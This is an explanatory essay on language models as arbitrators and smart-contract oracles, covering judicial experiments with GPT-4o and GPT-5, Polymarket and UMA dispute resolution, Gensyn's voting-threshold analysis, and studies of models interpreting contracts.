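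Sheppard wrote before capable chatbots were widely available, and the cost pressure he described has eased. Developers no longer have to translate "aesthetically pleasing" into code, since they can give a model the words themselves. He predicted that falling costs could bring mainstream readings back into favour. But the temptation may return when someone has to check the judge. It is easy to establish the right answer about the contrast between two colours but very hard to do so about beauty, so a developer who wants a high accuracy score has a reason to steer the judge towards contrast.

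Replacing jurors with a machine takes away a form of democratic participation, whichever reading the machine applies. Sheppard thought this loss unavoidable, but it matters less here because parties who send a dispute to an arbitrator also give up the jury, and few people think a dispute over an $8,000 website needs one.

### A war crimes appeal

A model given the standard's own words might still apply them like a fixed formula. The best evidence comes from two experiments in which models decided cases that researchers had previously given to American federal judges. Both test whether a model follows the formal law when something else favors a different outcome, though neither concerns the quality of anyone's work.

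In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 judges. Spamann and Klöhn adapted it from the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, for helping Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. A trial court had convicted the defendant, and the participants decided the appeal. They received the trial court's opinion, a statement of agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that the defendant had "specifically directed" the help towards the crimes.

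The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the participants read an earlier decision that held specific direction unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and half read one that required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal issue.

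Sympathy for the defendant mattered a great deal to the judges. Spamann and Klöhn reported in 2016 that the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points, while precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o instead followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, upholding the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time precedent called for it. Law students in the same experiment behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges, and Posner and Saran got broadly similar results from many other models.

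Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of their paper that Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. If later models do the same, telling one to "be flexible" about a contract may change its explanation without changing its verdict.

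The thirty-one judges were spread over four versions of the case, an average of fewer than eight per version, so their figures are rough. The case, an international war crimes appeal, is also unusual. Critics said it doesn't resemble a judge's normal work, which is partly why Posner and Saran ran another experiment.

### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Their next experiment gave GPT-5 the car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had designed for federal judges. It is useful here mainly because it directly compares a rule with a standard. A passenger injured while a friend was driving had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages, such as pain. The question was whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. Under Nebraska law, the driver would personally have to pay roughly half of the $750,000.

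Posner and Saran kept all eight versions of the original. The court sat either in Wyoming, which uses the rule, or in South Dakota, which uses the standard. The accident happened in one of two other states, and both friends lived in the other. Details such as a job as a paramedic or drug dealer, or time spent caring for a sick aunt, made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic.

Sympathy didn't affect GPT-5's decisions, and this time it didn't affect the judges' either. The judges' choices looked rather random. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, as lawyers would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

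GPT-5 seems to have applied a standard as if it were a rule in South Dakota, where its record was perfect. Under the state's "most significant relationship" test, a court weighs several connections, including where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. GPT-5 always chose the state where both friends lived. That was the intended answer, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 weighed all the connections or only looked for the shared home state.

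Posner and Saran acknowledge a further problem with the comparison between Wyoming and South Dakota. The two states differ in whether they use a rule or a standard, but also in which facts they treat as important. Wyoming looks to the place of the accident, while South Dakota looks mainly to the parties' home. A judge who thinks people's home state should govern their disputes would do better in South Dakota for a reason unrelated to vagueness.

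A more informative test would change the facts that a standard makes relevant but a simple rule would ignore. The two friends might still live in Nebraska but work in Kansas, where they met, and be on their way home from the office. If a model's answers never changed as the connections to Kansas increased, that would be good evidence that it had replaced the standard with a rule. For the café, the test would keep the mustard pages and change the brief, so that the owner asks for something calm in one version and a 1970s diner in another.

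### Is strict legality what the parties want?

Although the model scored 100% and the judges 52%, Posner and Saran don't conclude that the model is the better judge. A judge who departs from the formally correct law may be trying to avoid an unjust result. Legal realists have long argued that judges do this for moral and practical reasons, and that the law develops and keeps public support partly because they do. If the realists are right, Posner and Saran write, a model that strictly applies the formal law could endanger the rule of law.

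They offer two explanations for the models' behavior. Developers may have trained them to respect the law, or the models may have absorbed the "official story" in judicial opinions, where judges say that they follow the law and rarely mention anything else. Spamann and Klöhn's judges, for example, discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons but left out the defendant's character, which seems to have influenced them most. A model trained on written opinions learns how judges justify decisions but may learn much less about how they make them.

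Eric Posner returned to the subject in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He doubted that models' stated reasons actually drive their decisions. He also suggested that AI may catch on in private arbitration before it does in courts, because it is much cheaper.

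The case against formalism is weaker for private contracts than for public courts, because a café that hires a designer isn't trying to develop the law. Lisa Bernstein's *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996) found that American grain and feed traders' own arbitrators enforced written terms strictly, even though the traders were often flexible with one another while relations were good. Traders could be generous because they knew they could fall back on the exact terms if the relationship ended. A strict, predictable model might suit them well.

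But those traders could rely on detailed trade rules. The café and the designer wrote "aesthetically pleasing" because they didn't want to settle the details, or couldn't afford to. That phrase gives a strict judge no formal answer to follow, so a model that judges formally has to apply a formula the parties never agreed to. Where there is a formal answer, as with the requirement to use the supplied logo, a strict judge could rule against a designer over a trivial mistake like the one Cardozo excused in the case of the wrong pipe.

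Different models may also apply different formulas. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a test of whether models would advise breaking a contract. Of two models released in 2025, GPT-5 advised it every time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Their advice fell almost entirely on opposite sides of a debate lawyers have had for more than a century, over whether a contract is a promise to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. Giving advice isn't the same as judging, but a café and a designer who leave a term vague and name a model to apply it may be choosing between these views without knowing it.

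## How does a verdict reach the money, and what is the oracle problem?

A model's verdict on the café's website doesn't transfer the $8,000 by itself. A human escrow agent could read the verdict, call both sides if it looked absurd, and then make a bank transfer. A smart contract carries out an absurd verdict just as it would a sensible one, so it matters a great deal how the verdict gets into the program and who can stop the payment.

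### From the verdict to the payment

A smart contract consists of instructions of the form "if X, then Y". Ter-Martirosyan (2025), in *Smart Contract Accountability Problems*, repeats a common comparison with a vending machine, which releases a chocolate bar once somebody inserts enough money. The café's version would work roughly like this:

1. The café and the designer agree on a program that records their blockchain addresses, the price, the deadline and the address of the oracle.
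2. The café sends $8,000 in digital dollars to the program. Neither side can now withdraw the money except in the ways the code allows.
3. The designer delivers the site and records a digital fingerprint of the files on the blockchain, so that nobody can swap them unnoticed.
4. The oracle, a service on an ordinary computer, passes the contract, the brief and the site to the language model. It sends the model's answer to the program in a signed message.
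5. The program checks the signature. If it belongs to the named oracle, the program pays the designer on a yes and refunds the café on a no.

The program can't visit the website, because the computers that maintain a blockchain can use only information that is already on it. Running the model there is also impractical, because all of those computers would have to repeat the same calculation. Allen and colleagues note that computing this way can cost several orders of magnitude more than renting an ordinary server.

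So in the last step the program checks who sent the answer but can't check whether it is right. It rejects a yes forged by a stranger but releases the money if the named oracle wrongly answers yes. A court might later order the designer to repay the money, but the program won't take it back unless somebody wrote code for that.

### Three different problems

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting true, unmanipulated information into a program that acts on it automatically. The term covers several problems with different remedies.

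One problem is false data. In Ter-Martirosyan's example, two people bet on a horse race through a smart contract, and the oracle reads the result from a single website that names the wrong horse. The usual remedy is to consult several sources and take the majority answer. This works well for race results and exchange rates, which many people record independently. It helps the café much less, because there is only one website to inspect and nobody else keeps records about it.

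An official source can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, describes a bet on when a US government shutdown would end. The rules relied on a government office's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update the site until the 13th, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

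Another problem is that the reporter may have a stake in the answer. If the café's owner acted as the oracle, the owner could keep $8,000 by typing "no". The same conflict of interest arises outside blockchains. Hall points to credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, where committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred.

The remaining problem is that honest, well-informed people can disagree about what the question means. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on a peace deal with Iran stalled because the deal was interim and the rules required "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Better data about the agreement wouldn't have settled what "permanent" meant. "Aesthetically pleasing" raises the same problem for the café.

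### How Polymarket settles a bet

The betting site Polymarket has run into all of these problems with large sums at stake. Traders buy tokens for one outcome, such as Yes or No. Polymarket redeems winning tokens for $1 each, and losing tokens become worthless.

Some bets need no judgment. A bet on whether bitcoin will rise over the next hour is settled by comparing two average prices from a data feed from Chainlink, a company that sells oracle services. Most other questions go to UMA, a blockchain project with an "optimistic" oracle, which treats an answer as correct unless somebody objects in time.

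Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer is wrong or premature. Anyone then has two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer is final. A dispute leads to a second proposal, and if someone disputes that one too, the holders of UMA's digital token vote after a debate of one or two days. The whole process takes four to six days.

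Votes count in proportion to the tokens each voter has staked, or locked up in order to vote. According to UMA, voters submit their choices in scrambled form for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, so nobody can copy the early votes. Voters in the minority pay a financial penalty, according to the crypto news site DL News. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer also needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens, or the vote rolls over to another round.

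Polymarket's guide says that anyone may propose an answer, but in August 2025 UMA's token holders voted for a version of its oracle that accepts proposals only from approved addresses, as reported in The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). The first list had 37 addresses, which belonged to employees of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, and to users with good records. Anyone can still dispute an answer.

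UMA reports that nobody disputes 98% of its answers, and that over 80% of the disputes are about whether somebody answered too early. Only about 0.4% of all answers are disputed over their content. That is a good record, although an undisputed answer may still be wrong.

The café would have trouble copying this arrangement. A two-hour window works on a busy betting market because many traders with money at stake are watching. Only the designer would be watching for a wrong "no" about the website, and the designer might be asleep for the whole two hours.

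The size of the bond also affects whether a verdict is worth challenging. Suppose a designer who challenges a verdict forfeits $750 if they lose and collects their fee if they win. If the fee is $8,000, a challenge is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 9%. If the fee is $600, the chance has to be above 56%, so many designers with a reasonable complaint wouldn't pursue it.

### Was it a suit?

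Polymarket's best-known dispute was over the word "suit". According to the technology news site 404 Media, Polymarket opened a bet on 22 May 2025 on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's invasion. At a NATO summit in late June he appeared in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt.

Dozens of outlets, including the BBC, PBS and *The New York Times*, called it a suit, according to the crypto newsletter Bankless. But its style was unconventional, and an identical bet in May had ended in No even though he had worn a similar black outfit then. Proposers answered Yes, others disputed that answer, and the question went to the token holders three times.

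| Dispute opened | Leading answer | Its share of the vote | Share for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

These figures come from PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*, which also records that the bet closed as No on 8 July after $242 million of trading.

Everyone had seen the photographs, so the facts were not in dispute. People disagreed about what "suit" meant. A tailor, a newspaper reader and a trader who remembered the May ruling could each give a different answer in good faith.

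There was a reasonable argument for No. If a similar outfit had not counted in May, traders could fairly expect it not to count in June. Judges follow precedent for much the same reason. But someone who didn't know about the May bet and relied on the ordinary meaning of the word would have felt cheated by a No.

This kind of vote can be nearly unanimous even when honest people disagree about the question, so the lopsided votes don't show that more than nine in ten voters thought it wasn't a suit. Votes are weighted by tokens, so a few large holders can produce a landslide. The penalty for being in the minority also gives voters a reason to predict how the others will vote. Someone who thought it was obviously a suit, but expected the others to follow the May ruling, had a financial reason to vote No.

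### Voters who had placed bets

A few months earlier, Polymarket had taken bets on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Ukraine had not signed one by then, but the bet paid out as Yes. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, published by Gensyn, which is developing its own AI oracle, says that one holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced the result and that $7 million in bets settled on that result.

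It is well established that the market settled incorrectly. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* also describes the bet as prematurely and incorrectly settled, and quotes Polymarket's promise to build systems to prevent a repeat. The claim about a single holder is less certain, because an answer needs 65% of staked tokens. A holder with a quarter of them would have needed voters with another 40% to choose the same answer. Those voters may have joined for profit, or because they expected to be on the losing side otherwise.

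Clearer wording, such as "a matching jacket and trousers, with a collared shirt", might have prevented the argument over the suit. It would have done little for the minerals bet, because people already knew what signing a deal meant.

Later investigations suggest that many voters have a reason to care who wins. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarizes a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet that depended on the answer. The ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

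Voters with a stake didn't necessarily vote dishonestly, since the evidence may have favoured their side anyway. But a careful cheat would bet from an account that nobody could link to their votes, so the one-in-five figure may be too low. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

Disputes are also becoming more common. The Defiant (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket bets by June, more than in all of 2025.

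### Putting a model in the reporter's place

A language model owns no tokens and has placed no bets, which makes it an attractive replacement for a reporter with a stake in the outcome, but it also has to be accurate. The GPT-4o test mentioned earlier, which Chainlink ran and describes in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, used only Polymarket bets with more than $100,000 of trading each.

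The system first rewrote each question to make the dates explicit. It then searched the web, collected the full text of the pages it found, and had GPT-4o work out the answer from them. About 178 of the 1,660 answers were wrong. GPT-4o answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly, compared with 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones.

GPT-4o had particular trouble with questions about time, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether an interest rate rise had come before or after a report on economic growth. Chainlink attributes this to the model's weak grasp of chronology and to news articles that seldom state how often events happened or in what order. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and late-2026 models would probably do considerably better on such questions.

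UMA has tried something similar with a bot that works alongside human proposers. According to UMA, some of the bot's components produce answers and others look for mistakes. When UMA introduced the bot, it published the bot's answers on social media instead of submitting them to the blockchain. Allen and colleagues report that the bot was right 99.3% of the time on sports and asset prices but 75% of the time overall, partly because it often answered too early.

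They put the accuracy of human answers to UMA's oracle at 98.2% and conclude that models still make significantly more errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a human proposer can skip a confusing question or wait another day, while GPT-4o had to answer every question in its test. Also, if UMA measures accuracy against the final outcome, an undisputed human answer automatically counts as correct because it becomes the final outcome.

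Chainlink's scores have a related weakness, because the company compared GPT-4o's answers with the outcomes Polymarket had recorded. A model that answered Yes to the suit question would be marked wrong, even though its answer agreed with the BBC. The 84.3% score on politics therefore measures how often the model matched Polymarket's outcomes, which is close to accuracy when the question is clear but much further from it when the answer depends on a disputed word.

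### Fixing the model in advance

Someone still has to choose the model and write its instructions, and that person may also have a stake in the outcome. Hall describes a proposal to fix the model and prompt before trading starts by putting both on the blockchain. Traders could then inspect them and stay away if they disliked them.

Hall argues that such a judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable. If traders know that a model reads "suit" narrowly, the price of a Yes token will fall. This argument works well in a market with thousands of traders, but it is weaker for the designer, who has a single job and no market price to consult. Trial verdicts on drafts might give the designer some of the same information.

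Recording a model's name doesn't prove that anyone ran it. An operator could promise one model and use a cheaper one, or type in an answer by hand. Allen and colleagues describe several remedies. In one, the operator runs the model inside a protected part of a chip that certifies which program produced the output. This slows the model by less than 7%. In another, the operator supplies a mathematical proof of the calculation, but this took about a minute for a model with 18 million parameters, and leading language models are thousands of times larger.

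Even a perfect certificate proves only that this model gave this answer to this input, not that the answer is correct. If the model wrongly concluded that the booking form was broken, the certificate would only show the café and the designer where the mistake came from.

GenLayer sells a blockchain designed for such judgments, in which several models check one another. It assigns a case to a small group of validators, the operators who confirm transactions, and each runs a language model. One validator proposes an answer, and the others vote on whether it passes a test that the contract's developer wrote. A party who disagrees can pay to appeal to a larger group.

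This makes it harder for one dishonest operator to decide a case, but it offers less protection if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Chainlink, which sells a rival approach to combining answers, worries that models increasingly share training data and biases.

ERC-8183, the draft standard for AI agents' jobs, is much simpler because it relies on a single evaluator. That evaluator could be a program that collects a verdict from a system such as UMA or GenLayer. The standard makes payment straightforward, but the parties still have to solve the oracle problem when they choose the evaluator.

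### How many votes should it take to overrule a model?

Gensyn proposes keeping UMA's token vote but letting a language model give the first answer. It argues mathematically that if the first answer is neutral, it is safe to require far more than a simple majority to overturn that answer.

Suppose the model is wrong with probability *e*, no matter who has bet on what, and overturning its answer takes a share *a* of the vote. Suppose also that an attacker wants the wrong outcome and everyone else votes honestly.

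The model is right with probability 1 − *e*. The attacker then needs a share *a* of the vote to overturn the correct answer. Gensyn measures how easy this is by the share the attacker doesn't need, 1 − *a*. Multiplying this by the probability that the model is right gives (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*).

The model is wrong with probability *e*, and in that case the attacker only has to prevent a correction. Honest voters need a share *a* of the vote to correct the verdict, so an attacker with slightly more than 1 − *a* can stop them. The ease of this attack is *a*, and multiplying it by the probability that the model is wrong gives *ea*.

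Gensyn defines vulnerability as the larger of the two results:

max{(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*), *ea*}

Raising *a* makes the first attack harder and the second easier, so the best *a* makes them equally hard. Setting (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) = *ea* gives *a* = 1 − *e*, and the vulnerability there is *e*(1 − *e*).

If the model errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With a simple majority, the same model would have a vulnerability of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is ten times as high.

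The result depends on the model's independence. If an attacker can influence the first answer, as an interested human proposer can, then *e* might be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case becomes the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*, which is never below one half, so nothing can do better than a simple majority. (Gensyn treats UMA's vote as a simple majority and leaves out the 65% requirement.) The café can't assume this independence either, because the designer prepares the material the model reads and could try to mislead it.

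Chainlink's error rates give very different thresholds for different subjects.

| Question | Error rate | Best threshold | Vulnerability | Share that can block a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, GPT-4o | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.003 | just over 0.3% |
| Gensyn's example | 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | just over 5% |
| Politics, GPT-4o | 15.7% | 84.3% | 0.132 | just over 15.7% |

The last column shows the drawback of a high threshold. Gensyn says that nine wallets hold nearly half of UMA's voting power, an average of about 5% each. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* also reports that nine wallets strongly influence the votes. At a 95% threshold, one or two such wallets could block the correction of any mistake they profited from. If most voters are honest, a lower threshold would let them correct more of the model's errors, so Gensyn's rule makes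 the most sense for parties who trust the model much more than the voters.

It also requires a true answer. Without one, *e* is undefined, and "honest voters" can't mean those who vote for the truth. Gensyn acknowledges this, giving the suit as an example, and recommends more precise wording for ambiguous questions. But the café and the designer chose "aesthetically pleasing" partly to avoid having to work out precise wording.

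Suppose a model had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit and Polymarket had used the 95% threshold. The share of votes against Yes ranged from 92.74% to 94.56%, so no vote would have reached the threshold, and the people who bet on Yes would have been paid. The formula does not show whether the threshold would have stopped a manipulated vote or protected the model's mistake.

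## Can models work out what a contract requires?

A model that judges the café's website has to read the contract before it looks at the site. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two American law professors, proposed that courts use language models to help interpret contracts. They tested this on real contract disputes and argued that models were already good enough to help in many cases.

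One of the disputes was a Florida divorce in which the prenuptial agreement measured the marriage from the wedding to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and Arbel and Hoffman looked at those probabilities directly. OpenAI's davinci-003, a model from 2022, gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first".

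Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Generative Misinterpretation*, using a later version of the same model because OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003. The later version rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second". They point out that a diamond's mass shouldn't depend on whether you weigh it on a pan balance or a digital scale. Both models are very old now, but contracts often outlast models, so a newer version could still change the answer.

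Grimmelmann and colleagues call this a reliability gap, and they describe a second problem that consistency wouldn't solve. Suppose researchers ask thousands of people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. The survey might give the same result every time, but it would measure people's beliefs, not the sun's temperature. Similarly, the café and the designer could name one model and one set of instructions in their contract and get consistent answers, but they would have no reason to think the answers match what they meant.

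Part of this objection concerns courts, whose decisions need reasons that the public can accept. That part has less force between two parties who agreed to the procedure, and Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that consent can justify procedures in arbitration that would be unacceptable in court. But before agreeing, the designer would still want to know how often the model misreads a contract.

Testing whether a model can work out what a contract requires takes a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to score the model's verdict against. Grimmelmann and colleagues wrote that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Once a dispute starts, each side has a reason to misreport what it meant, and a court's ruling is only another reader's opinion. Arbel and Hoffman quote this line in *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026) and try to overcome the problem with an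 experiment that has a known right answer, whereas most earlier tests had to measure something else.

### Rewording the question

Researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself even if they don't know the right answer. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's first article, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rewordings of each, and found that models' judgments depended heavily on the wording.

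Choi reported how widely the model's judgments varied across rewordings, but not how often a rewording changed the outcome. Arbel and Hoffman estimated that rate from Choi's numbers for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. In two of the five disputes, at most 1.8% and 3.0% of rewordings changed the outcome. In a third, between 2% and 9% did. In the other two, the ranges were 28–52% and 31–47%.

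So the wording hardly mattered in some disputes and almost entirely determined the answer in others. All five disputes came from hard-fought appeals, so they are probably less clear than most questions about a contract. Arbel and Hoffman also have an interest in the outcome, since they were defending their own proposal. But they are right that the method of measurement matters. In one dispute, the probabilities of the model's first word implied that at least 28% of rewordings changed the answer, while the model's stated confidence implied at most 3.5%. Choi also didn't let the models reason before answering.

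When a model rewords a question, the meaning may change slightly, and a different answer could then be correct. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, avoided most of this problem by writing nine fixed versions of each question. They used 138 imaginary insurance claims based on real policies. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system. Some versions ask whether the insurance covers the driver, with the options given as "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others ask, for example, whether it does *not* cover the driver, or whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement.

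The study tested 15 models, including a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-4 (2023) and several of Meta's Llama models (2024). In all but nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model and a claim, the model gave different answers to different versions of the question.

This result makes the better models look less consistent than they are, because one odd answer in nine counts the same as a near-even split. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 claims, while one of the smallest Llama models split five to four on 129 claims. Some versions are also confusing for people, such as a question about whether they disagree that somebody is not covered.

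The smaller models also had a more basic fault. When Purushothama and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer, three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 claims. Such a model is consistent, but it is right only when the correct answer happens to be the one it always gives.

The 2026 version of the study, *Prompting from the bench* by Purushothama, Min and colleagues, states a narrower conclusion. Most of the models tested had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions, and the study shows that this isn't enough for reliable legal interpretation. The paper also describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. That is encouraging for anyone using a recent model, though the follow-up tried fewer versions of each question.

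Sensitivity to wording matters more when one side writes the question. If the café's owner could try 20 wordings and submit one that produced a refund, even a small rate of reversals would help the owner. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on the question before the work starts, but a different wording might still have given a different result.

### Agreement with ordinary speakers

When American judges interpret a text, they often ask how ordinary speakers of English would understand it. Purushothama and colleagues could test this because an earlier study had asked more than 1,300 native speakers to judge the same 138 claims, with about 30 people judging each.

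GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each claim was covered. Purushothama and colleagues used those probabilities to predict the majority view and were right 83% of the time. A program that always answered "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The 83% figure is slightly inflated because they used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no.

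In one of the misses, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracked, and the paint ruined her floor and walls. Her insurance policy covered an "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, while only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage. The question had drawn attention to the words "internal source", which fit a bathtub, but the definition also required the flow to be water, and the tub held paint.

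Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. In a separate study of terms from decided court cases, Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority 78% of the time, and 83% when there was a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. They add that GPT-5's answers in the follow-up were steadier but still didn't match people's closely.

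In Choi's data, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points on everyday questions, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person differed from it by 21 to 23 points. On this measure, one of these models matched the average answer about as well as one person did. This is weak support for using a model as an arbitrator, although a human arbitrator is also only one person.

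Some researchers doubt that training gives a model special knowledge of ordinary meaning. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" means. He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from so much everyday writing. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that this reasoning is based on a misunderstanding of how models work.

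The insurance study, which Waldon and Schneider also worked on, summarises the argument. A model asked what a word means probably draws on what people have written *about* the word, such as dictionary entries and online arguments, and much less on how people use it. If asked what "aesthetically pleasing" means for a website, it might then repeat advice from design blogs, even though the café's customers have never read any and may like the colour mustard.

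Waldon and colleagues also edited Newsom's questions slightly until the models gave the opposite answer. They did this for only two questions and were trying to make the models fail, so their results don't show how often an innocent change of wording would reverse an answer.

### Hiding a clause that the parties wrote

One way developers train language models is to hide part of a text and have the model predict it. Arbel and Hoffman adapt this method in a new experiment. They took real, signed contracts and hid a clause in each. They then described a dispute that the clause would settle, showed readers the rest of the contract, and asked them to choose among four possible outcomes. They could mark the answers against the hidden clause.

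The main experiment used three disputes:

- A talent agency had a contract with the rapper Polo G, who would receive $40,000 for performing in Europe. In the dispute, the artist slips and falls, and the show doesn't take place. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission anyway, unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hired a law firm for a third of whatever he recovered, or 40% if the firm had to file a lawsuit. A day later he accepts $60,000 directly from his employer and tells the lawyers that he no longer needs them. The hidden clause made him pay the full percentage if he settled without their consent.
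- A bottle manufacturer, CKS, supplied a drinks company, Milo's Tea. Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need an extra 110,000 bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause let CKS charge for certain stock that it had produced because of an order or forecast.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six leading language models of the time. Each model took the test 20 times. Members of the public chose the right outcome 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and the models 88%. Guessing would give 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 88% and 97%. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, scored 82% and 70%.

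The lawyers' small lead over the public wasn't statistically significant. The models' lead over every human group was large, but some of it may have come from people not reading carefully. People earning about $12 an hour for an online survey had little reason to study a long contract closely. In the talent agency's contract, Arbel and Hoffman left visible another sentence that nearly settles the dispute: "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." Only 32% of the public got this dispute right, while the leading models got it right more than 90% of the time.

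Careful reading is still useful to the café. If the designer and the owner have exchanged a brief, a contract and 60 emails, a model might notice the one relevant sentence that a tired arbitrator could miss.

### The bottle contract

A second question tested whether readers who found the right outcome also understood its limits. About 26% of the human readers and 54% of the model runs got both questions right, compared with about 6% for guessing. The models did worst on the bottles.

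Every model run included this dispute, and in 84 of the 120 attempts (70%) the model correctly answered that Milo's had to pay because CKS had relied on its forecast. The models did better than the lawyers and about as well as the public. Many of the lawyers wrongly thought that CKS could charge only for signed purchase orders, an arrangement that is sensible and probably common but not the one these parties had agreed on.

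The follow-up question was how much CKS could charge. The bottles would cost $8,516 at the price listed in the contract and $8,950 at the current market price, while the raw materials and storage came to $6,400. Under the hidden clause, CKS could choose between the market price and the cost of raw materials and storage. The model did not give this answer in any of its 84 runs, while people did much better. In 81 runs it chose the contract price alone, and in the other three it said CKS could choose between the contract price and the market price.

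Arbel and Hoffman think that the price list at the start of the contract misled the models. The models' guess was reasonable, because a buyer who has to take bottles would normally pay the agreed price for them. The mistake was small here, since CKS would presumably have picked $8,950 and lost only $434. But a system that pays money automatically has to get both the winner and the amount right, and in this case the models got the amount wrong even when they picked the right winner.

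The bottle dispute also shows that having the written clause doesn't remove all doubt about the right answer, because someone still had to interpret the clause to write the answer key. The clause applied to stock that CKS held because of an order or forecast, if that stock had also become obsolete, had stayed in CKS's warehouse for more than three months, or was left over when the contract ended. One of the four answer options was that Milo's had to pay because the bottles had been held for an extended period. Arbel and Hoffman marked it wrong because they considered the forecast decisive, though they admitted that the option was tempting and the clause's grammar awkward. A reader could fairly reply that the forecast alone wasn't enough under the clause, and that CKS could send the bill only because of the long storage.

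### Removing and reversing the contract

A model might do well in this experiment without learning anything from the contract. Law firms usually protect themselves against clients who settle without telling them, so anyone who knows the business could guess the second hidden clause.

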